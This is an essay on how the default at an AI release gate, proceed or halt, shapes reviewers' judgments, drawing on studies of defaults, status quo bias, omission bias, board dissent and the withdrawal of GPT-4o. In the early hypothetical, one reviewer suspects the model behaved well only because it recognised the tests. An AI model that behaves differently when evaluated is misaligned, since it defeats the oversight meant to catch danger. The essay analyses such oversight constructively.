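Now suppose management has run no tests of its own. It chose the date in the spring because earlier models had all passed and it trusted the five reviewers to catch anything serious. It would have chosen the same date for a dangerous model, so the chance of a real problem is still 20%. If the fourth reviewer assumes that management has evidence the model is safe, she will lower her estimate to 6% and say nothing.

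On day eleven, management makes the corresponding mistake. Suppose it initially put the chance of a serious problem at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and expects each reviewer to have an independent 50% chance of finding and reporting a real one. Each reviewer's silence then halves the odds. After five silences the odds are 1 to 288, a chance of about 0.3%, so management launches with confidence.

But only three of the reviewers were silent because they were satisfied, and their silence alone would bring management's odds to 1 to 72. The fourth reviewer saw odd answers, which should raise those odds. If she also began at 10%, the answers multiplied her odds by 2.25, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4. Multiplying management's odds by the same amount gives 1 to 32, or 3%, which is almost nine times the chance management believes it is taking. The fifth reviewer suspected that the model behaved well because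 it recognised the tests. If that is right, the three satisfied reviewers learned nothing from its good behaviour, and the chance rises to 20%.

These figures are invented and assume that the satisfied reviewers did not copy one another's silence, but the error does not depend on the exact numbers. The fourth reviewer treated management's confidence as separate evidence, although it came from the reviewers. Management then counted her silence as a fifth test result. Neither side was dishonest, and each would have been right to defer if the other had known more.

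People may naturally avoid reading too much into someone's acceptance of a default. *Exploiting asymmetric signals from choices through default selection* (Leong, Yin and McKenzie, 2019) describes earlier research showing that observers learn more about someone's views when that person leaves a default than when they stay with it. A manager who thinks this way would give little weight to silence at a gate that defaults to proceed. But a summary that reads "five reviewers, no objections" makes it easy to forget that the reviewers may only have left the default in place.

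### What a default halt reveals

A default halt can suggest to reviewers that management expects danger. Krijnen and colleagues cite a study of two Swiss communities where residents became less willing to accept a nearby nuclear waste facility when they were offered compensation. Presumably they took the offer as a sign that the facility was especially hazardous, although some may have resented what looked like a bribe. Reviewers might similarly read a halt as a warning and search the file more thoroughly.

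How much reviewers should infer from a halt depends on which models have to wait. OpenAI's gate applies only to models that the company has already judged highly capable in a dangerous area, so a reviewer there has learned something about the model before the review starts. If a company holds back every model, including minor updates, the reviewer learns nothing about any one of them from the halt. People may not infer much from it in practice either. In the replication of McKenzie's studies, participants saw a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling was. A rule that nothing ships without approval may likewise seem neutral, while "proceed unless someone objects" seems to show that the company wants the release.

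A default can also change how serious a departure from it seems. In another experiment that Krijnen and colleagues describe, Americans read about a country with either opt-in or opt-out organ donation. Under opt-in, they rated donating as comparable to leaving one's wealth to charity, while under opt-out they rated it as closer to letting someone go ahead in a queue. When the default is to halt, signing a release may therefore feel like personally vouching for the model, at least the first few times.

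A reviewer's feeling that the default is recommended may not last through a long run of safe releases. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) had people choose 100 times between a recommended default and an alternative. In one version, the default paid one point less than the alternative in 90% of rounds but ten points more in the rest, which made it slightly better on average. In the experiment where the default was already selected, about 90% of people accepted it at first, but only 38% did by the third round. Acceptance averaged 33% over all 100 rounds, compared with 89% when the default was always the better option.

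The researchers attribute this to people's reliance on a few past cases. A loss that occurs one time in ten is missing from 59% of random samples of five. If one model in twenty were dangerous, a reviewer who thought back to five earlier models would have a 77% chance of remembering only safe ones. In each case, the halt would have delayed a good product for nothing, and she might come to treat her signature as a formality.

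The experiment probably exaggerates this danger. The two options swapped places at random, so people could tell them apart only by the "recommended" label, which they could use to find the riskier option. Release reviewers always know which option halts the release. Roth and colleagues predict that if people could tell the options apart without the label, a protective default would still help slightly, with 46% rather than 40% choosing the safe option in the last round. But their participants saw after every round what the other choice would have paid. A company that holds back a dangerous model may never find out what harm it avoided, so its reviewers would remember the delays more easily than the benefits.

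## Attachment to the current state, and how staged release changes what that state is

A reviewer may prefer to leave things as they are even if she finds it easy to object and doesn't take the default as advice. That preference should make her cautious before a model's first release, but reluctant to withdraw the model once people are using it. In a staged release, attachment to the current state could therefore make the public safer at the first review but less safe at later ones.

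### Choices with and without a current state

In one question, Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students how a highway safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When none of the four options was the current state, 18% gave 70% of the money to cars. When the commission already divided its budget that way, 52% kept the arrangement. When it divided the budget differently, 16% switched to 70% for cars.

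This was one of the largest differences in the questionnaire. Pooling the questions, the researchers estimated that making one of two otherwise equally popular options the current state would split the vote 59% to 41%. With four such options, the current one would get 38.5% and each of the others 20.5%. Options that most people already favoured gained least from being the current state, so a reviewer's attachment to the current state should matter most when she has no strong view.

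The students earned nothing for careful answers. In discussions afterwards, most accepted that people in general had favoured the current state, but seemed to doubt that they had done so themselves. Release reviewers may be no better at noticing this preference in themselves.

In another part of the questionnaire, students set the current state through their own earlier choice. They managed an airline and chose how many aircraft to lease in each of two years, and they could change the lease at no charge. When the economic forecast for the first year was bad, 62% chose a large fleet. When the first year's forecast was good and the same bad forecast came in the second year, 79% chose a large fleet for the second year. The researchers designed this version of the task to give the cleanest evidence. Of three other versions, one gave broadly similar results, one showed differences small enough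 to be due to chance, and one gave weak results in the opposite direction.

Xiao and colleagues repeated four scenarios from the original study and found the bias in three. It was strongest for the safety budget, weaker for a choice between jobs and weakest for investments. They calculated that the original study had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, so its individual percentages are imprecise. They suggested that the fourth scenario, about car colour, did not show the bias because changing the colour takes one word to the dealer and has a predictable result, while someone considering a new job may imagine moving house and losing friends. If that is right, some of the apparent bias in the other scenarios was reasonable caution about drawbacks that the questions did not mention.

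### Health plans and pensions

Real decisions have consequences, but bias is harder to identify in them. Only about 3% of Harvard employees changed their health plan each year, but the rest may have been satisfied with theirs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared long-standing members with new employees, who faced the same choice but had no current plan. Among people aged 32 to 41, 12% of new employees chose the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, while 33% of those who had first enrolled before 1980 were in it. In every age group, long-standing members were two to four times as likely as new employees to have this plan.

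Some existing members may have stayed in their plans to keep their doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan in 1985 that still let members choose any doctor, 466 people moved to it from the traditional plan, about 5% of everyone enrolled in any Harvard plan. Existing members were evidently willing to switch when the new plan resembled the old one. The comparison with new employees is good evidence of attachment, but some of that attachment may have been reasonable.

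The pension data are less convincing evidence of status quo bias. Every year, members of a large retirement scheme for American teachers and academics could change for free how they split new contributions between bonds and shares, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. However, new members mostly split their money much as existing members of the same age did, so the existing members might have made the same choice again if they had started afresh, although only one in three members thought their original choice had been informed.

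### Losses and the order of reasons

The best-known explanation for status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. People measure gains and losses from the current state, so they favor a change only if its gains are considerably larger than its losses.

Suppose a release brings benefits worth *u* and risks worth *s* on the same scale, and a reviewer multiplies any loss by *λ*, a number greater than 1. Before the release, the public has the safety of not being exposed to the model, and releasing it gives that up. Afterwards, people have the benefits, and withdrawing the model gives those up. She therefore decides as follows:

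Not yet released: release if *u* > *λs*

Already released: withdraw if *s* > *λu*

If *u* is 10 and *λ* is 2, she releases the model only if the risk is below 5, but withdraws it only if the risk is above 20. A reviewer without loss aversion would use 10 as the limit in both cases. Suppose the loss-averse reviewer estimates the risk at 4 and approves the release, and a month later new evidence raises her estimate to 15. She leaves the model in use, although she would have refused to release it if her first estimate had been 15.

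Loss aversion is probably not the whole explanation. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even in questions that described no gains or losses, such as the one about the safety budget.

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, proposed that people first think of reasons to keep what they have, which makes it harder to recall reasons for the alternative. The researchers asked members of an online panel to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. Some read that the bulbs were incandescent and cost $9 in total, and others that they were energy-saving and cost $54. The contractor offered to swap them without charging for labour.

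In the first experiment, 190 people wrote down their thoughts before choosing. The share who chose incandescent bulbs was 44% when the contractor had already fitted them and 20% when he had fitted the other kind. People tended to list more arguments for the fitted bulbs, and to list them earlier. Those who thought the contractor wanted them to keep the bulbs were no more likely to keep them. In the second experiment, 126 people chose first and wrote down their reasons afterwards, with similar results (47% and 24%).

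People who already prefer one kind of bulb might list arguments for it first, so a third experiment, also with 126 people, set the order. When participants had to begin with arguments for the fitted bulbs, which kind was fitted made a difference of 39 percentage points. When they had to begin with arguments for the alternative, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance.

This supports the idea that the order of reasons matters but does not prove that order causes the usual attachment to the current state. Each group had only about 30 people, and no group chose its own order for listing reasons. Starting with the alternative may have pushed people away from the fitted bulbs just enough to cancel some other attraction to them.

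Chambers (2023), in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, accepted Yam and Feldman's plan to repeat the light bulb study with 1,500 people. Yam and Feldman argue that the original study measured status quo bias and not a default effect, because the bulbs were already in place. They planned to vary the fitted bulbs and the preselected answer separately, and to add versions with neither.

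The two explanations are compatible, since Dinner and colleagues present the order in which people think of reasons as a possible cause of apparent loss aversion. Their account suggests that a reviewer at a release gate would think first of what could go wrong with an unreleased model. If the model already had 5,000 users, she might think first of their praise and then find it harder to recall the odd chemistry answers.

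### What the current state is at each gate

The table below shows who would probably feel a loss if the company withdrew the model. It is conjecture, because no experiment has tested how release reviewers' attachment changes as a model moves between stages.

| Current state | Who would feel a loss | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Engineers and researchers, perhaps including reviewers | A tool they use every day |
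| Use by trusted partners | A few client firms and the staff who deal with them | Products in development and a lead over rivals |
| Limited release | Early users and the product team | Work built around the model and progress towards a launch |
| General release | Users, outside developers, sales staff and investors | A service they rely on and the income from it |

Internal use can change the current state before the formal review begins. If engineers have written code with the model for two months, the five reviewers may already be using it themselves when their ten days start, which would make it a familiar tool to them even though the public doesn't have it yet. Anthropic's 14-day wait before research use delays this change, but only for research use.

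With each stage of a release, more people would feel a loss if the system were withdrawn, and they are better able to complain. It is much harder to hear from the people a withdrawal would protect.

After a limited release, a company can expand access, leave it unchanged or withdraw the model. Status quo bias favours leaving access unchanged, so attachment to the current state does not explain why a company would move from one stage to the next. In the loss-aversion model, a reviewer would still demand that the benefits of each expansion be twice the added risk. Under staged release, each expansion would then need good evidence, and each withdrawal would need even stronger evidence of danger.

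An announcement can remove the caution about expanding. Once a company has told customers that everyone will get the model on day eleven, the customers and the sales team may already think of it as theirs. If the reviewer also sees it as theirs, she will treat cancelling the launch as a loss. In the example above, she would then stop the launch only if she put the risk above 20, rather than above 5, even though nobody outside the company had used the model yet.

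The size of one stage could also influence the size of the next. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to divide scarce water between a town and nearby farms, and found that the previous commissioner's allocation influenced theirs. Students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average when he had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. A reviewer choosing how many people should get a model next might pick a larger number after a trial with 100,000 users than after one with 1,000, even if both trials had taught her the same amount.

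Companies can make a limited release easier to approve by pointing out that they can end it at any time. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a similar sales technique, offering customers a full refund if they return an item. During the trial, customers stop looking for alternatives and come to regard the item as a deliberate purchase. A reviewer who approves a limited release because it is reversible may likewise find at the next review that ending it would take a tool away from people who depend on it.

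She may also be more attached to the trial because she approved it. In a lottery experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite, people who had chosen their own card wanted an average of $8.67 to give it up, while those who were handed one wanted $1.96, even though the cards had the same chance of winning.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The reaction when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o shows how attached some users can become to a released model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that it had been ChatGPT's default for longer than any other model, excluding the original ChatGPT model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

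*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as regarding it as a companion, and 13% described work that depended on it. Some posts did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be unusually attached, so these percentages are weak evidence about users in general.

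Not all of the protest reflected status quo bias. Some people had spent months fitting the model into their work, and losing it disrupted that work whether or not GPT-5 was better. Others thought GPT-5 was worse, including one user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) who complained that it struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Lai argues that the removal of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest, although her data show only that the two were associated. People may resent losing an option even if they are not especially attached to it.

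A blind comparison would help separate attachment from quality. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention that in the 1980s, drinkers preferred Coca-Cola's new recipe by a large margin in blind tests but went on to buy three times as much of the old one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were colder and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If so, some users may have missed GPT-4o because it was familiar.

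OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates attachment, because it appears to include people on free accounts, who could not choose the old model. Still, most people seem to have accepted the new default, while a small minority made the effort to keep using GPT-4o.

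That minority had been large enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision in August. The company was replacing a product, not responding to a danger, so the episode does not show that it would have restored a model it considered unsafe. But users who felt they had lost a companion would probably also have protested a withdrawal for safety reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports that one researcher considered such attachment a safety concern in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement. How long a model has been in use probably matters too. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025, when it had hardly become part of anyone's routine.

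### Learning from each stage

A company may also keep moving forward because each stage has given it good reason to. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite a model in which a shopper picks one of two unfamiliar brands at random and stays with it if it proves reliable. The shopper never tries the other brand, but this is not bias, because only the first brand has passed a test. An AI model that has served 5,000 people for a month without trouble has also passed a test, which gives the company a reason to expand its release.

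The more likely a trial was to reveal a problem, the more confidence an uneventful result should give. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a serious flaw at 10% before a limited release. If a month of limited release would expose such a flaw 80% of the time, an uneventful month lowers the chance to about 2%, and expanding access may well be sensible. If it would expose the flaw only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%.

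The fourth reviewer's concern is probably closer to the second case, because few early users would spread a dangerous chemistry question over several messages. The fifth reviewer could learn more from the trial, since ordinary use might show how the model behaves outside tests if someone examines the records.

An experiment could separate learning from bias much as reversing a default does, but by changing only the current state. Two groups of reviewers would receive the same file, including the records of a month-long trial with 5,000 users. One group would read that the trial had ended on schedule and decide whether to restore access. The other would read that the trial was still running and decide whether to continue it. Both groups would have to record a decision, so neither would have a default. Both would also read that the users had an equally good replacement, so withdrawal would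 cause no disruption.

If people who read that the trial was still running approved the model more often, they would be giving weight to the current state itself, not only to what the trial showed.

A company could look for the same difference in its own reviews by asking people who approved the earlier stages and people who did not to judge the same file, much as Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared old and new members of health plans. This would be weaker evidence than the experiment, because the original reviewers might know something that isn't in the file.

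Reviewers' response to bad news can also help show whether they favor keeping a model in use because of what they have learned or because it is already released. Before the trial, they could write down which findings would make them refuse a release. If the trial then produced one of those findings and they kept the model in use, they would need to point to something else that had changed, such as a new safeguard or a real harm that withdrawal would cause. Their confidence should also depend on whether anyone was watching for problems. If their confidence rose after a month in which the monitoring system was broken, the increase would not come from anything they had learned.

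## Blame and silence among reviewers

A reviewer can study the file, reach a firm view and still keep quiet for fear of being blamed if she is wrong. The default affects this fear, because people tend to blame someone less for harm that follows from doing nothing. When several people review a model together, each can leave the objection to somebody else.

### Vaccine deaths and disease deaths

The best-known evidence on omission bias comes from the imagined flu epidemic. Most subjects set a limit on vaccine deaths well below the number of deaths from flu, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that reluctance to vaccinate shrank sharply when subjects read that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. Much of it was apparently reluctance to kill a child who would otherwise have lived.

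Missing information made people more reluctant. In Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), subjects were less willing to vaccinate if only a "risk group" of children could die from the vaccine, even though the overall death rate was the same and no test could identify the group's members.

Knowledge of outcomes also affects how people judge action and inaction. In one scenario from Ritov and Baron's *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (1995), subjects thought it better to change a production process than to leave it alone, as long as the decision maker did not know the result or knew only that it was an improvement. When the decision maker learned that the rejected option would have done even better, subjects judged the change more harshly than inaction. Ritov and Baron also found that subjects tolerated less vaccine risk when the decision maker would learn the outcome.

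The bias also seems to predict real behaviour. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed the bias tended to resist the vaccine. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed more omission bias in a scenario were less likely to get a free flu vaccination.

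Other researchers doubt that the bias is general. Connolly and Reb (2003) argued in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision* that the earlier questions had made people look more opposed to vaccines than they were. In their study of 103 students and 192 other adults, a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate when the two risks were balanced. People seemed to choose whichever option they expected to regret less, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

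Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, again found omission bias using methods meant to answer such objections. The bias depended largely on whether a person caused the harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acted. Some subjects had the opposite bias and preferred to act. Baron and Ritov argue that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority of people have it.

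The evidence is stronger for blame than for decisions. In a classic scenario, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. Of the 33 original subjects, 10 thought recommending it was worse and none thought silence was worse. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated this scenario and one about a car accident with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one version of each story. Participants judged the harmful act more immoral by about 0.45 standard deviations. With a difference that large, about two-thirds of those who read about the act would judge it more harshly than the average person judged the silence.

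The pooled estimate in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) is also 0.45, from 21 samples. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.14 to 0.77, and publication bias may have inflated it somewhat. The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

A release reviewer might therefore have little omission bias herself and still act as if she had it, because she expects other people to judge her that way. If a gate defaults to proceed and the model causes harm, she only failed to object, but if the gate defaults to halt, she signed the approval that led to the harm. The difference in blame may be smaller than in the vaccine studies, though, because a released model usually does harm through someone who misuses it, and people seem to mind indirect harm less. The characters in the tennis and accident stories also meant to cause harm, which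 reviewers presumably do not.

A company that used a language model as a reviewer could run into the same bias. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions that match the two gate defaults. In one dilemma, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer, and either waits for an instruction (the first version) or will go ahead unless someone objects (the second). A model that does nothing in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, so it is favouring inaction rather than either outcome.

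The share of dilemmas in which a model did this ranged from 6% to 55%, and in each of three model families the larger model did it less. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but also had the opposite problem, intervening in both versions 23% of the time. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias, and on a random sample of all their dilemmas the average rate was about 17% instead of 30%. The eight models are also smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

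### Which mistake people can see

Critics of the FDA have long argued that its officials have more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a good one. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, the victims of a harmful drug are identifiable and may appear on television, while hardly anyone can identify the patients who would have lived if a useful drug had come sooner. The agency also tends to correct the first mistake, because injuries give it a reason to withdraw the drug, but a drug that nobody can take produces no such evidence that delaying it was a mistake.

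Patients waiting for a treatment can complain too, if they know about it and an organisation supports them. In February 2026 the US Senate's Aging Committee held a hearing titled *From Regulator to Roadblock* (2026). A patient advocate, quoted in Fierce Pharma's *'Like talking to a brick wall'*, testified that the FDA had refused at least 23 treatments for rare diseases since the start of 2025. In July the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a statement that criticised the agency for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease and blamed the former commissioner, Makary, by name for damage to the agency's reputation.

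Delay attracts more blame when somebody is watching for it. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as an FDA deadline approaches. In another study, Carpenter found that the agency reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more media coverage.

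Leaver's more general theory, in *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behavior*, is that officials who want to serve the public may still make poor decisions because they want to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of sight. The paper tests this on US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. The published version, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, reports that commissions whose members served longer terms reviewed prices more often, and that households there had lower bills. Perhaps commissioners with secure jobs worried less about complaints from the electricity companies, although states with long terms may differ in other ways.

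At an AI company, a mistaken delay is probably more visible than a mistaken release. If the fourth reviewer stops the launch because of a few odd chemistry answers, her colleagues will quickly learn who did it, and the sales team can state what each lost week cost. If she stays silent and someone misuses the model, the harm may happen months afterwards to people she has never met, and investigators may not be able to trace it to the model. Nobody has measured how release reviewers weigh these two risks, but the difference in visibility suggests that a company reviewer would fear stopping a good release more than letting a bad one through, the reverse of what critics say about the FDA.

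When a company holds a model back because a reviewer objected, it may never learn what harm it avoided. A correct objection can therefore look the same as a needless one unless further tests find the problem.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a reviewer's decision to object can depend on whose name appears on the record. Suppose the fourth reviewer expects 1 unit of blame for an objection that delays the launch, unless tests then confirm the problem. She expects 10 units if the company releases a dangerous model and people trace the mistake to her. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a real problem, which tests would confirm half the time. Objecting would therefore bring blame in 90% of cases, for an expected blame of 0.9. If *t* is the chance that people would trace a bad release to her, silence has an expected blame of 0.2 × 10 × *t*, or 2*t*, so she expects less blame from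 staying silent whenever *t* is below 45%.

If the record shows only that "the review panel" raised no objections, *t* might be 10%, and objecting would bring more than four times as much expected blame as silence. If it lists each reviewer's opinion by name, *t* might be 60%, and objecting would be the safer choice. A default halt has a similar effect, because a release then requires her signature, and withholding it draws less attention than filing an objection.

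### Silence in a meeting

Suppose the five reviewers meet on day ten and the chair asks whether anyone objects. After a few seconds of silence, the chair writes "no objections" and moves on to the launch plan. The minutes record both doubters as agreeing, although one was undecided and the other was still working out how to phrase his doubt. Under the UN's silence procedure, states at least know in advance that silence will count as consent.

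The two doubters can also mislead each other. The fourth reviewer sees four calm colleagues and concludes that her worry must be odd. One of those colleagues is the fifth reviewer, who has a serious worry of his own but is reassured because she looks calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately disagree with what seems to be the group's view and each believes they are alone.

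Even if the two know about each other's doubts, each may hope that the other will object. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each doubter values an objection at 10, no matter who makes it, but the person who makes it bears a burden of 6 in time and blame. A lone doubter would object, because 10 is more than 6. With two doubters, let *s* be the chance that each stays silent. Objecting leaves a reviewer with 10 − 6 = 4. Waiting gives her 10 only if the other one objects, so it is worth 10 × (1 − *s*) on average. If they behave alike and cannot coordinate, they settle where the two choices are equally good:

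10 × (1 − *s*) = 4, so *s* = 0.6

Each of the two doubters then objects with a probability of 0.4, so both stay silent in 36% of cases. Adding the second doubter lowers the chance of an objection from 100% to 64%. With five doubters it would be only 47%, even though everyone in the room wanted somebody to speak.

The model's prediction is probably too pessimistic for real meetings, where two people with the same worry can agree beforehand who will raise it. The prediction also holds only if the doubters know about each other. A reviewer who thinks she is the only doubter can't expect someone else to object, but she may trust her doubt less.

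### How often directors vote no

Company boards offer some evidence on how often members of a formal body oppose management's proposals. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied minutes from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, held over a year at nine companies that the Israeli government controlled (*What Do Boards Really Do?*, NBER). The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time, and they had only one option in 99% of the matters they discussed.

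Listed companies in China have had to publish the votes of their independent directors since 2004. These directors do not work for the company, and part of their job is to protect outside shareholders from its managers and main owners. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every published case from 2004 to 2012 in which at least one independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals and estimate that dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented even once, and in 597 of the 859 cases the dissenter was alone.

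Rare dissent does not by itself show that directors are afraid or biased. Managers can drop a weak proposal before the meeting, or fix it after a director raises a concern by phone. Jiang and colleagues point out that managers who want to avoid dissent are less likely to put a dubious proposal to directors known to be strict. A strict board could therefore have fewer public disagreements than a lax one. The Israeli boards were also more active than one would think from their votes alone. In 63% of meetings they asked for more information or an update, took an initiative, or did not vote with the chief executive.

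Two hypothetical AI companies each develop 100 models, ten of which have serious flaws. At the first company, reviewers mention their concerns early, the developers fix nine of the ten, and a reviewer votes against the last one. At the second, all ten flawed models reach the vote unchanged. The reviewers notice every flaw but object to only one model, so the company releases the other nine. Both companies record objections to 1% of their models, so an outsider would need the earlier drafts, the withdrawn proposals or the reviewers' private opinions to tell the two apart.

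Comparing directors who vote on the same proposal avoids much of this difficulty. Jiang and colleagues found that directors in their first three-year term dissented less than those in their second. Chinese directors may serve at most two terms at a company, so only those in their first need management's goodwill to stay. Experience could explain part of the difference, since second-term directors have had longer to learn where the company's problems lie. Still, the result fits Jiang and colleagues' account, in which dissent usually brings an uncomfortable confrontation and a lower chance of reappointment, and sometimes the early loss of the seat.

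Blame for silence can make directors more willing to dissent. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that Chinese directors became more likely to vote against management after regulators penalised another director in their network for negligence. The effect was long-lasting and was stronger when the two directors shared personal characteristics.

Researchers disagree about whether dissent helps a director's career. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more seats on other boards and faced fewer regulatory penalties. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, which used directors' written opinions instead of votes, found no long-run reward, perhaps because Chinese companies prefer lenient directors. A release reviewer's prospects may be worse than those of the directors in either study, because her objection is usually confidential and a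 future employer may never hear of it.

Larger Chinese boards had more dissent, even after Jiang and colleagues controlled for other differences between companies. This counts somewhat against the volunteer's dilemma, which predicts that objections become less likely as the number of doubters grows. But a larger board is also more likely to include someone with a doubt, which may outweigh any tendency to leave the objection to others.

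Dissent rarely stopped a proposal in China, because a majority was enough to pass it. Its main effect was to warn outsiders, and share prices fell by an average of 2.6% around the vote. At an AI release gate, one objection may be enough to stop the launch. That would make objecting more useful, but it would also give colleagues more reason to resent the objection.

### Two doubters under two rules

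The rules for combining reviewers' answers can matter as much as how willing each reviewer is to speak. Suppose a release proceeds by default unless at least one of five reviewers objects. Three are satisfied and never object, and the two who have doubts each object with a probability of 0.4. If those two decide independently, both stay silent in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, and an objection stops the release in the other 64%.

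Now suppose the release is halted unless all five reviewers sign. The probability that each doubter refuses rises to 0.7, because a reviewer can refuse by leaving the form blank. Both doubters sign in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, so the release is halted in the other 91%. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The doubters' decisions are unlikely to be independent. They have the same manager and the same launch date, and each may watch what the other does. If *p* is the chance that each doubter objects or refuses, and *r* is the correlation between their decisions, the chance that the release stops is

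1 − (1 − *p*)² − *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0.6 would result, for example, if the second doubter copied the first in six cases out of ten and decided independently in the rest. A negative correlation means that each doubter is more likely to speak when the other does not, which can happen when two colleagues agree that only one of them will raise the matter.

| Correlation between the two doubters | Default proceed: release stops | Default halt: release stops |
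|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 71% | 97% |
| 0 | 64% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 78% |
| 1 | 40% | 70% |

With a correlation of 1, the company in effect has one doubting reviewer, though it believes it has two. The gap between the defaults hardly changes, because copying weakens both gates by similar amounts. A manager who frightens the whole panel would instead lower *p* itself. If *p* fell from 0.4 to 0.2 under default proceed, even independent doubters would stop only 36% of releases.

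Copying has the opposite effect if the company requires two objections to stop a release. Two independent doubters would both object in 16% of cases, but with a correlation of 0.6 they would do so in about 30%. If one reviewer tends to follow the other, an objection from the first therefore makes it more likely that the release stops.

All these figures describe how often the release stops, whether or not the doubts are justified. If the odd chemistry answers were due to chance and the model behaved just as well outside its tests, requiring every signature would still hold back a safe model in 91% of cases, compared with 64% under default proceed.

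## Whether trained professionals follow defaults: doctors, child-welfare screeners and pilots

Most people in the default experiments had no training in the decision and little at stake. A release reviewer is an expert whose mistakes could hurt many people, so she might ignore the default and judge the file on its merits. Researchers have tested this on doctors, child-welfare workers and airline pilots. Doctors mostly went along with the default. Child-welfare workers overrode it about a third of the time, often with good reason. Pilots almost always did the opposite of what their written rule required.

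### Doctors and automatic orders

Palliative care teams relieve the symptoms of seriously ill patients and help them decide which treatments they want. Hospital doctors normally have to request a consultation with the team. The National Institute on Aging's *Can palliative care consults in hospitals improve end of life care* (2024) describes a trial in 11 American hospitals where the record system ordered the consultation automatically, and the doctor could cancel it. The patients were aged 65 or over and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure.

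Doctors cancelled only 9.6% of the automatic orders for palliative care. Among the 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, 43.9% of those with an automatic order saw the palliative care team, compared with 16.6% of those whose doctors had to request it. This 27-point difference matches the average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices of all kinds, so medical training did not make doctors noticeably less susceptible to the default. The default must have affected orders more than visits, because about 90% of the automatic orders stood but fewer than half of the patients saw the team. Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care* suggests that the teams may not have had enough staff.

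Some doctors clearly thought about the order. Healio (2024) reports that for 53.1% of the cancelled orders, the reason given was that the patient had no palliative care needs at the time. In interviews by the PAIR Center, the University of Pennsylvania group behind the trial, hospital doctors said they were more willing to accept a consultation because they were short of time, and some said they lacked confidence in their own palliative skills. If they accepted the default, a colleague would handle a long and difficult conversation.

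The trial's main outcome was the length of the hospital stay, and the default did not change it. Patients with automatic orders saw the team more than a day sooner and more often left with a do-not-resuscitate order or moved to hospice care, but they were about as likely to die in hospital. Penn Medicine also reports a secondary analysis, which estimated that the median stay fell by 9.6% among patients who saw the team only because of the default. If such patients made up about 27% of the group, the average fall across all patients would be less than 3%, which the main comparison could easily have missed. The researchers had planned the secondary analysis in advance, but it requires more assumptions than the main comparison.

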